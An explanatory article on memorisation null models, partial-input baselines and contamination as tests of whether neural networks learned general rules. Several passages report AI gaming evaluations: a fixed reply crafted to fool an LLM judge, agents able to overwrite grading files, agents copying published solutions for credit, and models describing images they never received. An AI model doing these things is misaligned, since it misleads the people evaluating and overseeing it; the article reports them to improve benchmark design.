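# Memorisation null models: testing whether a neural network learned abstract structure

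## What is a memorisation null model, and why does a claim about learning need one?

A memorisation null model is a simple system that researchers run on the same test as a neural network to find out what score is possible without the ability they might credit to the network. It may be a table of stored questions and answers, a tally of which words tend to follow which, one narrow rule, or a network of the same design that has learned nothing. Researchers know in advance that the null model has no general method for the task, so if it scores as well as the network, the network's score is not evidence that the network has one. The word "null" comes from statistics, where the null hypothesis is the default explanation that an experimenter has to rule out first.

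Memorisation here means answering from stored training examples, without a rule that covers new cases. Abstract structure means a rule, an algorithm or a description of a situation that covers new cases, even those that lack the surface features of the training examples.

### How a network learns, and what its test score leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as a sentence or a photograph enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network combines the list it receives with its own weights and passes a new list to the next layer, until the last layer produces an answer. The lists passed between layers are called activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights change only during training. In training, a program compares the network's answer on an example with the correct one, shifts each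 weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. A network can reach a low error by storing the examples or by finding the rule behind them.

To tell learning from memorisation, developers keep some examples out of training and test the network on those. Accuracy on these held-out examples is the usual measure of generalisation, which is success on cases outside the training set. A network that is perfect on its training examples but no better than guessing on held-out ones has only memorised. A good held-out score is harder to interpret, because held-out examples from the same source can closely resemble training examples.

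Suppose a network is trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, using a random 8,000 of the 10,000 ordered pairs, and is tested on the other 2,000. A lookup table that stores the 8,000 answers and ignores the order of the two numbers would get about 79% of the test sums right without being able to add, because for a held-out sum like 37 + 45 it has probably stored 45 + 37. A program that adds only the final digits can't add the full numbers either, but it would score 100% on a multiple-choice version where only one option per question ends in the right digit. That program relies on a surface heuristic, which is a narrow rule, based on a superficial feature, that happens to give the right answer on many items.

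Results on real tests have the same competing explanations. To check whether a child can follow another person's beliefs, psychologists tell a story in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while he is away, then ask where he will look for it. A language model that answers "blue" may have kept track of Maxi's belief. But van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the same answer can come from a surface heuristic or from a copy of the test in the training data. The presence of test items or their answers in training data is called contamination. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell adds a possibility between storing answers and learning a rule, which Subbarao Kambhampati named approximate retrieval. In this case,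 the model never saw the question but pieces together an answer from similar questions it did see.

Mitchell's group has some direct evidence that a model can give the right answer without using the intended rule. They gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models a set of grid puzzles, each built around one basic concept such as "inside" and "outside", and asked for both the solution and the rule. When the models produced a correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people who got the grid right. A model may not have followed the rule it stated, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often the models used a rule other than the intended one.

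### Claims about behaviour, representation and mechanism

The claim "the model follows Maxi's belief" can mean three things, and each meaning needs a different null model. Van Duijn and colleagues separate these meanings as levels of evidence.

At the behavioural level, the claim is that the model gives the right answers. The null model is then another way of producing answers, such as a store of published stories of this type or a rule that always names the first place the story mentions. That rule gets the standard version right, but it fails if the cupboards have transparent doors, because Maxi can then see the chocolate when he returns. The altered story therefore distinguishes the rule from a system that tracks what Maxi can know.

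A representational claim is about what a network's activations contain. Researchers test it by training a probe, a small model that predicts some property from the activations, here the place where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations contain that information in some form. The comparison has to be the same kind of probe on material without the structure in question, or on the same activations with arbitrary labels (a control task). A lookup table can't serve as the comparison because it has no activations. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced language models' activations with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. Probes on these embeddings recovered much of what other researchers had read from the activations, such as the locations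 of cities, though probes on the activations still had a real advantage.

The mechanistic claim, that the network uses the information to produce its answer, is the most demanding, because a system can contain information it doesn't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which experimenters could read an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people sorted the objects. To test for use, a researcher alters the activations to shift the encoded belief from blue to green and checks whether the answer changes to match. A suitable null is an edit of the same size in a direction that carries no information about Maxi. If that edit changes the answer to "green" just as often, the first edit showed only that the network is easy to disturb.

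Even a clean mechanistic result can show that a component matters without showing what it does, a distinction Hu and colleagues draw. They also note that when researchers disable parts of a language model, later parts partly make up for the loss, so the measured effect combines the disabled part's own contribution with the response of everything downstream. Mechanistic evidence is also scarce. It requires access to the weights, and van Duijn and colleagues find it strongest in narrow domains, such as networks trained on games of Othello, where editing the encoded board changes the network's moves.

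### What a fair null shares with the network, and what it lacks

A fair null model has the same training data, test items and metric as the network, but lacks the structure that the claim is about. If their scores differ, that structure is a candidate explanation. If the null model also had only a tenth of the data, or an easier marking scheme, the difference would have several possible causes.

Whether a null model lacks the relevant structure depends on the claim being tested. The lookup table for sums, above, ignores the order of the two numbers, so it has one fact of arithmetic built in. It is still a suitable null model for the claim that a network learned to add, but not for the claim that a network learned that order makes no difference, because the table already contains that fact.

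The need for matching is clearest in research where memorisation is itself the claim, and the null is text that the model cannot have memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, begin with the extreme case of asking a language model to repeat a passage from its training data. The model succeeds, but it repeats passages from outside its training data equally well, so the success has nothing to do with memory. In a more serious test, they gave the model OLMo 2 32B the start of Wikipedia passages from its training data, and it reproduced the next ten tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly in about 7.5% of cases. For matched passages absent from the training data, the rate was about 1.8%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. That estimate is only as good as the matching of the control passages,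 which had the same source, format and length as the training passages and were scored in the same way.

A badly matched null can reverse a conclusion. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) examined a standard test for whether an image generator copies its training images, which checks whether generated images lie closer to the training images than other real images do. The test will flag a generator that produces only very typical images, even if it copies nothing, because typical images lie close to all real images, including those the generator never saw. In a simulation where the generator had no access to its supposed training set, the standard test indicated copying at nearly ten standard deviations. Majhi and Bagchi instead randomly shuffled which real images were labelled "training" and checked whether the generated images were unusually close to the original training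 set. They were not (p = 0.91, meaning that about nine shuffles in ten gave a result at least as strong). Across 24 real generators that reproduced essentially nothing, the standard test flagged ten, while a count of near-duplicates, judged against the shuffled labels, flagged none.

If the null model scores as well as the network, the score does not support the claim that the network learned abstract structure. The network may still have learned it, because a test that a lookup table can pass is too easy to reveal the difference. If the network scores higher than the null, the null cannot fully explain the result, but other simple explanations still might, so researchers usually need more than one null.

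### Why the comparison is not with chance

Published scores often come with a chance level, such as 25% on a test with four options. Chance is the weakest null model because it describes a system that ignores both the training data and the question, so almost any system that has learned anything will beat it.

Suppose that 30% of the items on a four-option test also appear, with their answers, in the training data. A lookup table answers those correctly and guesses the rest, so its expected score is

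0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.475, or 47.5%.

A network that scores 60% is 35 points above chance and 12.5 points above the lookup table. Only the second figure bears on whether the network learned something beyond its stored answers.

Scoring only the unduplicated items is better still, because networks that differ in how much they recall can reach the same overall 60%. A network that recalls every duplicate gets (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.70, or about 43%, of the other items right. A network that recalls nothing in particular, and does equally well on both kinds of item, gets 60% of the unduplicated items right. Subtracting the lookup table's 47.5% from the overall score leaves 12.5 points for both networks. On the unduplicated items alone, the lookup table scores 25%, and the networks score 18 and 35 points higher. Dropping 300 of 1,000 items does shrink the sample, which raises the standard error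 for the first network from about 1.5 points to 1.9. The duplicated and unduplicated items should also be about equally hard, or the unduplicated items alone will be an easier or harder test than the full set.

The 30% in this example is plausible. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They found at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in one of the model's training sets, an error the developers have since fixed. Rewordings are more common and harder to catch. Every item in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one training example that posed the same task in different words or supplied the key to solving it, so MBPP has no clean items left to score under this broad definition of a duplicate.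 The standard filters combined removed under 1% of the duplicates they had found.

Clean items have a further weakness, which is that they remove stored answers from the comparison but not the effect of practice on the same kind of puzzle. The same researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half. On ZebraLogic, it rose by 11.5 points on the half with duplicates and by 6.5 on the other. Related benchmarks mostly showed no such gain, though the one paired with MuSR was so hard for Olmo 3 that the lack of a gain there means little. The network had learned something that carried over to new items but was apparently specific to the benchmark.

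### Morgan's canon and Clever Hans

The habit of testing a mundane explanation first took shape in animal psychology, where stories of reasoning dogs and horses were common in the late nineteenth century. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan laid down the rule now known as Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental process if a lower one can fairly account for it. He reasoned that any given animal may be at an evolutionary stage before the higher process developed, so anyone who claims it has that process must supply the evidence.

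Morgan's canon does not favour explanations for being simple. Morgan wrote in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Saying that a dog reasoned is often the simpler explanation. Similarly, "it learned to add" is a shorter description of a network than a list of 8,000 stored sums, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true. Morgan also allowed an observer to explain a particular act by a higher process if independent evidence shows that the animal has that process.

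The best-known application was to a horse in Berlin called Hans. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him to answer questions by tapping a hoof, and by 1904 many educated observers believed that he could read, count and calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst arranged trials in which nobody present knew the answer. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that when Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time if the questioner didn't. For addition, two people each whispered one number in his ear, so that neither knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioner knew the sum.

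Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. He was right in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. In over a third of the earlier trials with small blinders, nobody could be sure whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he got 72% of these uncertain trials right. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans needed no visual cue.

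Hans saw a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst had first removed the cue, and Hans's performance collapsed. He then supplied the cue without the arithmetic, which is the step a null model repeats. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. A questioner could also start Hans tapping by stooping slightly, without asking a question.

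## How much of a test can be passed without the input that matters?

A system can score points on most tests without receiving the question. Its score depends on how often each answer is correct and how the test is marked, so researchers measure it by running systems that ignore the input and systems that receive only part of it.

### Guessing, and always giving the same answer

A system that picks at random among k options gets 1/k of the items right on average. A system that always gives the most common answer, known as a majority-class baseline, does at least as well and often much better. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the answer is "2" for more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video. A program that always answers "2" gets all of those questions exactly right without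 using the video.

To estimate how much of a multiple-choice score is more than luck, suppose that a model knows the answers to a share a of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = a + (1 − a)/k.

A score of 60% gives a = 47% with four options, but only 20% with two. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of intuition about training neural networks, gave four models the same questions with between two and ten options. The formula accounted for at least 94% of the variation in each model's accuracy. However, it overestimates a when a model can rule out some wrong options without knowing the answer. If a model always eliminates two wrong options out of four and then guesses, it will score about 50%, and the formula gives a = 33%, as if the model knew a third of the answers.

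The score expected from chance also rises when researchers report the best of several attempts. On 100 yes/no questions, one random guesser should get about 50%, but the best of ten should get about 58%. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) recommends using this expected maximum as the baseline when researchers try many prompts on a small test and report only the top score.

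An interactive test may have no simple formula for chance performance, in which case its designers have to measure it. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through psychology experiments, used a script that pressed a random valid key on every trial, and ran it ten times per task. In an early round, the script met four of the behavioural criteria too easily. *CogArena* tightened two of these, dropped one and replaced the other.

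### One fixed reply to every instruction

Chatbot tests often have no answer key. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model judges a chatbot's replies to 805 instructions against those of a reference model, and the chatbot's score is the share of comparisons it wins. A length-controlled version of this win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long replies. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a null model that returned the same text for every instruction. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, when the best verified chatbot had 57.5%.

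The text won because its formatting caused the judge to misidentify what it was comparing. Fixed replies that only praised themselves or asked for a high mark won less than 1% of the time. The judge could evidently recognise an ordinary irrelevant answer, so the 86.5% measures how well a deliberate cheat could do and is little evidence of how chatbots that did not cheat got their win rates. But Zheng and colleagues developed the text on a different, public set of instructions, so the cheat did not require access to the test.

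The researchers also tried two defences, and neither was enough. When they kept the judge's marking form secret and published only paraphrases of it, the win rate stayed above 90% in a trial with a smaller judge. A filter for improbable text let through a simpler version of the reply, which had a win rate of 76.8%. On 23 October 2024 AlpacaEval's maintainers merged the researchers' request, *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (xszheng2020, 2024), into its public repository, which records the weakness but does not fix it.

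### Agents that do nothing

The next year, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provided a checklist for designing tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching a database or editing files. Its recommendations include using judges that resist manipulation and reporting the scores of trivial agents.

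One of their examples is τ-bench, in which an agent serves the customers of an airline or a shop. Some customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns empty replies therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks. Doing nothing is like always answering with the majority class. A better test would keep the impossible tasks, because refusing an improper request is a skill, but would also check that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it couldn't be changed.

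*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found the retail flaw still present in the released scoring code, where an empty run passed 5 of 115 tasks. Designers can avoid this problem, or at least find it before release. *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents that use online services, reports that an agent sending only one uninformative reply passed none of its 397 tasks.

Zhu and colleagues also found faults in the marking of other benchmarks:

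- In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the files that checked its work and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.
- KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, varied the numbers it fed to a program but never their arrangement in memory, and so overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
- In part of OSWorld, a test of computer use, websites had changed since its release, and a leading agent scored 28 points too low.

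Seven of the ten benchmarks assessed had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill, or could not pass even with it. Seven had marking that could accept wrong results or reject right ones.

A null model shows that a shortcut exists, but not whether capable agents take it. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, using the records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. For each run, a language model checked whether the test had exposed a shortcut, whether the agent had used it, and whether the agent had received credit for the result. On AutoLab, a benchmark of research and optimisation tasks, 24 of 36 runs had earned misleading credit. One AutoLab task was to find an efficient sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The best known network is public, and the agent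 got full marks for writing it out with no sign of a search.

The AutoLab figure rests on only 36 runs, and Shao and colleagues did not rerun those tasks with the shortcuts closed, so nobody knows how far the scores would have dropped. They had that comparison for Frontier Science, a set of research problems where agents often found the source paper and copied its solution. Scores on the same tasks were 0.447 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when agents had no access to the source. The audit also appears to miss cases. On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, it caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones. Most other benchmarks had far lower rates, and five had no misleading runs at all. In WildClawBench, a test of long real-world tasks, an empty submission got full credit.

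### Removing the premise

A partial-input baseline is a model that sees only part of each item. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the standard procedure. The researcher deletes the same part from every training and test item, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training items, and scores it on the reduced test items. Comparing that score with the majority-class baseline shows how much the remaining part helps predict the answer, and comparing it with the score of a model trained on complete items shows how much the removed part adds.

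Retraining matters because a model trained only on complete items may fail on incomplete ones simply because they are unfamiliar. With large language models, researchers often skip retraining and just leave the part out of the prompt. This takes less compute, but it measures only what the model can already do without that part, not what it could learn to do.

The method became well known through natural language inference. In this task, a model is given a premise, such as "Animals are running", and a hypothesis, such as "Animals are outdoors". It labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral otherwise. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues and, separately, Poliak and colleagues trained models on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on the premise, so these models should have done little better than guessing among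 the three labels. On SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, Gururangan and colleagues' model got 67.0% right.

Crowdworkers had written the hypotheses, and they tended to use particular words for particular labels. Someone who has to contradict a picture caption quickly may well write that nobody is there, so a model trained on thousands of items can learn that "nobody" goes with contradiction. Researchers call such a pattern an artefact of the dataset. A person reading through the items will not notice it, because each one looks normal.

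A model given the premise may use it even when the hypothesis alone is enough for a high score. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier based on BERT, an early language model, which scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% from both sentences, a gain of about 18 points. Because so much of the score was achievable without the premise, the 88.3% on its own is a poor measure of reasoning about pairs of sentences.

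### Answering from the options alone

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, removed the questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks and gave four language models only the answer options. The benchmarks were ARC (school science), MMLU (mostly college subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). The models beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. LLaMA-2 70B did best, with 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a machine wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may reveal many of the answers.

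The researchers then investigated how the models did it. To test for memorised answers, they supplied the question but made all four options identical, so that only a stored answer letter could help. The models did no better than the majority-class baseline, with one small exception. This rules out only exact recall, because a model that had seen the options in a different order would also fail this test. Next, the researchers showed the models one option at a time. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was lower than with all four options together, so the models were also using relations between the options, such as whether one stands out from the rest.

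The last explanation they tested was that LLaMA works out the question from the options. They had it write a question to fit the options and then answer that question, and its accuracy was about the same as from the options alone. In a sample of ARC items that LLaMA answered correctly this way, 43 of the invented questions had an answer among the options, and 42% of those 43 meant the same as the original question. When LLaMA chose a wrong answer, its question never matched the original. Reconstructing the question takes knowledge of the subject, so success without the question is not always shallow. Reconstruction can't account for the whole score, though, because most of the invented questions differed from the original.

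Newer models do the same. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. The researchers also read 180 written reasoning traces from three models. In some, the model relied on crude cues. For example, one question asked which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, a Gemini model correctly picked the engine, reasoning that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, it chose the glass bottle. But in many traces, the model recalled relevant facts or tried to work out the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% if it was wrong. The traces may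 not reflect how the models reached their answers, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had already seen the test.

A strong language model that isn't shown the question is therefore a doubtful null model for some claims. The hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018 could not infer a missing premise. GPT-5 may be using the same science knowledge that ARC's designers wanted to measure, so scoring 55.7% without the question does not show that it lacks that knowledge. But 55.7% is still the right baseline for the narrower claim that a model's score depends on reading the question.

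One remedy is to withhold the answer options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. Multiple-choice scores were a good guide to performance without options only when the models reasoned before seeing the options.

### Questions about images, without the images

Tests of visual understanding have the same weakness. The largest recent study of it, *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), tested four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro) on questions from six benchmarks with the images or video left out. Three benchmarks were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three were medical (VQA-RAD for radiology, MicroVQA for microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM for clinical questions). The prompts did not mention that anything was missing. On average, the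 models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. The average for this share on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

These percentages are ratios of one accuracy to the other, with no correction for guessing. VQA-RAD consists of yes/no questions, so a model that scores 80% with images would keep 62.5% of that score by guessing at random. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 got 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing among five options from both scores lowers this to 57%, which is still a large share.

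Asadi and colleagues also state that in every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them. Their counts for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA do not fit this. The model answered 32.1% of the questions correctly without images (335 of 1,042) and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points, which is more than its accuracy without them.

The models rarely pointed out that the image was missing. On 200 questions about non-existent images, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, which is the "mirage" of the title. Miah (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models on a larger set of questions. Training may be part of the cause. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows that when the question alone nearly settles the answer, a model that ignores the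 image has almost as low a training error as one that uses it, so training does little to favour using the image. Across the ten domains in that study, having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

Asadi and colleagues then trained a text-only Qwen-2.5 with 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), small by current standards, on the public questions of ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On held-out questions it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The result shows that a model can learn to outscore experts using only the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray. It doesn't show who is better at reading X-rays, because the model had trained on more than half a million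 questions from the same source and the radiologists had not.

Prompting and retraining can give quite different results on the same benchmark. Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts until they had a score for every question. On VSI-Bench, training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7, so the benchmark contains many patterns that a model can learn without watching any video. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the score barely changed, from 34.2 to 33.6. Yet GPT-4o, with no special training, correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, probably from general knowledge.

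Ordinary training data can teach these patterns too. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

The wording of the prompt also matters. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 subject categories, better in 5 and equally well in 2. They suspect that a model answering as if the image were there uses patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. The evidence is thin, because they tested one model and didn't examine its internals, and the instruction may have just made it more cautious. In either case, telling the model to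 guess can underestimate how much of its normal score it gets without the image, so a fairer null removes the image and keeps the normal prompt.

To repair the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but many of those questions may have been sound. With three independent random guessers, at least one would be right on 49% (1 − 0.8³) of five-option questions. All three models had answered every remaining question wrongly without the image, so a model that often gives the same answer with the image is bound to do badly. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance. Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are suitable only for comparing the three models with one another. Even in that comparison, the two changes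 in ranking depended on differences of a point or two on about 500 questions, which is within sampling error.

Brown and colleagues compared this kind of pruning with random removal. When they removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions that were easiest to answer from simple statistics, the gap between the trained video model's scores with and without video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they removed the same number of questions at random, the gap stayed at 12.4 points.

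### What a low partial-input score leaves open

Feng and colleagues argue that a low partial-input score rules out only patterns within the part that the model saw. A pattern may exist only in the combination of two parts, with no hint of it in either one. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a dataset has no artefacts, although designers sometimes treat it as proof.

Suppose that a dataset has 400 pairs of sentences, and that through some accident of preparation, the full stops at the ends of the sentences follow this scheme:

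| Premise has a full stop | Hypothesis has a full stop | Pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100 | Follows |
| Yes | No | 100 | Does not follow |
| No | Yes | 100 | Does not follow |
| No | No | 100 | Follows |

Half of the 200 hypotheses with a full stop follow from their premise, and so do half of the 200 without one. A hypothesis-only or premise-only model that looks at full stops gets 50%. A model that sees both sentences can get 100% by checking whether their punctuation matches, without understanding either sentence. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI on the same principle, with code words in place of full stops.

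They also found a real case in SNLI, where giving their hypothesis-only classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise, raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. With that word, the classifier solved 15% of the items it had previously got wrong (4.5 of 29.9 points), which researchers would have classed as hard. One of them had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and a premise that ended in "camera". A person can't tell from "camera" whether the boy is crying, but the training data contained several premises about children smiling at a camera, each paired with a contradictory hypothesis about crying, and the classifier had apparently learned the association.

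More partial-input tests would catch more such patterns, but nobody can list every combination in advance. For instance, a rule that counts the words two sentences share needs both sentences, so neither a premise-only nor a hypothesis-only model can reveal it. SWAG, a forerunner of HellaSwag, used wrong answers chosen to fool a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers, but BERT solved the dataset easily when given the full input. Feng and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering may make a dataset only hard enough to defeat the classifiers used in the filter.

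## Could the network simply have stored the answers?

Unlike a partial-input model, a lookup table receives the whole question, but it can answer only by finding that question, or a similar one, among those it has stored. Addition is a good example because it is easy to calculate how well such a table should do. Suppose a network is trained to add two whole numbers, each from 0 to 9,999. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8 ordered pairs, and the training set is a random 1% of them, or one million.

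### Exact tables

An exact lookup table answers only when the input matches one it has stored. If an input had several answers in training, the table keeps the most common one. The builder should first remove differences in spacing, capitals and the like. Otherwise, the table will treat "37+45" and "37 + 45" as different inputs and miss duplicates that a network could easily exploit.

The exact table has no stored answer for held-out pairs, so it has to guess. For addition, the best guess is 9,999, the most common sum and also the average, but it is right for only one pair in 10,000. On a test drawn from all 10^8 pairs, the table would look up 1% of the answers and guess the rest, scoring 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1%.

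### Nearest-neighbour tables

A nearest-neighbour table replaces the fallback with the answer to the most similar stored question. Asked for 3,712 + 4,085, it might find 3,709 + 4,089 and return 7,798, which is one too many. How well it does depends on how its builder measures similarity:

| Distance between two pairs | Held-out sums exactly right | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, with each pair as a point on a grid | 6% | 6 |
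| Number of digits that differ | 0.5% | 2,600 |
| Difference between their sums | 99.98% | Under 1 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. Counting differing digits works badly because 9,712 + 4,085 differs from the question 3,712 + 4,085 in only one digit, but its sum is 6,000 too high. The last distance works almost perfectly because computing it requires addition, so a table that uses it can't serve as a null model for a claim about addition. The same problem can arise, and be harder to notice, when researchers measure similarity with another neural network, because that network's activations may already contain the structure in question.

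The choice of metric matters just as much. With straight-line distance, the table gets 94% of held-out sums wrong, but its typical error is only about 6 on sums that range from 0 to 19,998. Its R², the share of variation in the answers that it accounts for, is therefore 0.999998. A network with an R² of 0.99999 would do worse than the table, with a typical error of about 13. A network that got half the sums exactly right would beat the table on exact matches, even if occasional large errors gave it a worse R². Exact match is the better metric for the claim that a network adds, while squared error suits the weaker claim that it estimates the size of a sum.

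### Splits that control similarity

With a random split, nearly every held-out pair has a stored pair close by. Researchers can make the test harder for the table by holding out every pair in which both numbers lie between 4,000 and 4,999. The nearest stored pair is then always outside that block, and the table's typical error rises from about 6 to about 200. A network that has learned to add should do about as well inside the block as elsewhere. If a network's errors grow towards the middle of the block, it is probably relying on nearby examples.

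With a harsher split, the network might fail even if it hadn't memorised anything. If the researchers held out every pair in which either number was in the 4,000s, no number in the training set would have a 4 in the thousands place. The block avoids this problem because 4,321 still appears in training, paired with numbers from outside the block. Researchers have applied the same idea to the board game Othello by removing every game with a particular opening from a training set.

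A single split gives only one point of comparison between the network and the lookup table. Plotting the accuracy of both against the distance to the nearest training example shows whether the network's accuracy falls off as the table's does.

### How much a network can store

Whether a table of all 10^8 sums could fit inside the network depends on the network's storage capacity in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely.

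Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small language models on random sequences of tokens. Such data contain no rule to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Picking one token out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a sequence contained 704. The researchers then calculated how many bits someone who had the trained model would still need to write the data down. A token to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. The difference is what the model has stored:

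bits stored = bits in the data − bits still needed with the model.

The models stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits per weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the models did not use most of the added precision to store data.

Other estimates are lower. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found about 0.8 in transformers (the design behind most language models) with roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. They counted only one random label per example, whereas Morris and colleagues counted every token in a sequence. Song and Ye also trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, and with strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking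 the weights. Either could reduce storage, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which differences matter.

For the addition table, there are 19,999 possible sums. Specifying one takes about 14 bits on average, allowing for the fact that middling sums are more common than extreme ones. The full table therefore contains about 1.4 × 10^9 bits and the training set about 1.4 × 10^7. The number of parameters needed to store them is:

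| Bits per parameter | Full table | Training set (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (every bit of a 16-bit weight) | 88 million | 0.9 million |
| 3.6 (Morris and colleagues) | 390 million | 4 million |
| 2 (made-up facts) | 700 million | 7 million |
| 0.8 (Song and Ye) | 1.8 billion | 18 million |

The three measured figures are lower bounds on capacity, because they record what training stored, and better training might store more. Ruling out a stored table for certain requires an upper bound, and the first row is the safe choice. A network with 16-bit weights and fewer than 88 million parameters cannot contain the full table, however it was trained. Between 88 and 390 million parameters, the argument depends on the measured capacity being close to the true one.

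A parameter count can mislead if it ignores how many bits each parameter holds. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved that a transformer can store N labels for well-separated inputs using a number of parameters that grows as √N, apart from logarithmic factors. For 10^8 sums, √N is 10,000, but 10,000 weights could hold 1.4 × 10^9 bits of answers only if each weight had about 140,000 bits of precision.

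### What counting can and cannot exclude

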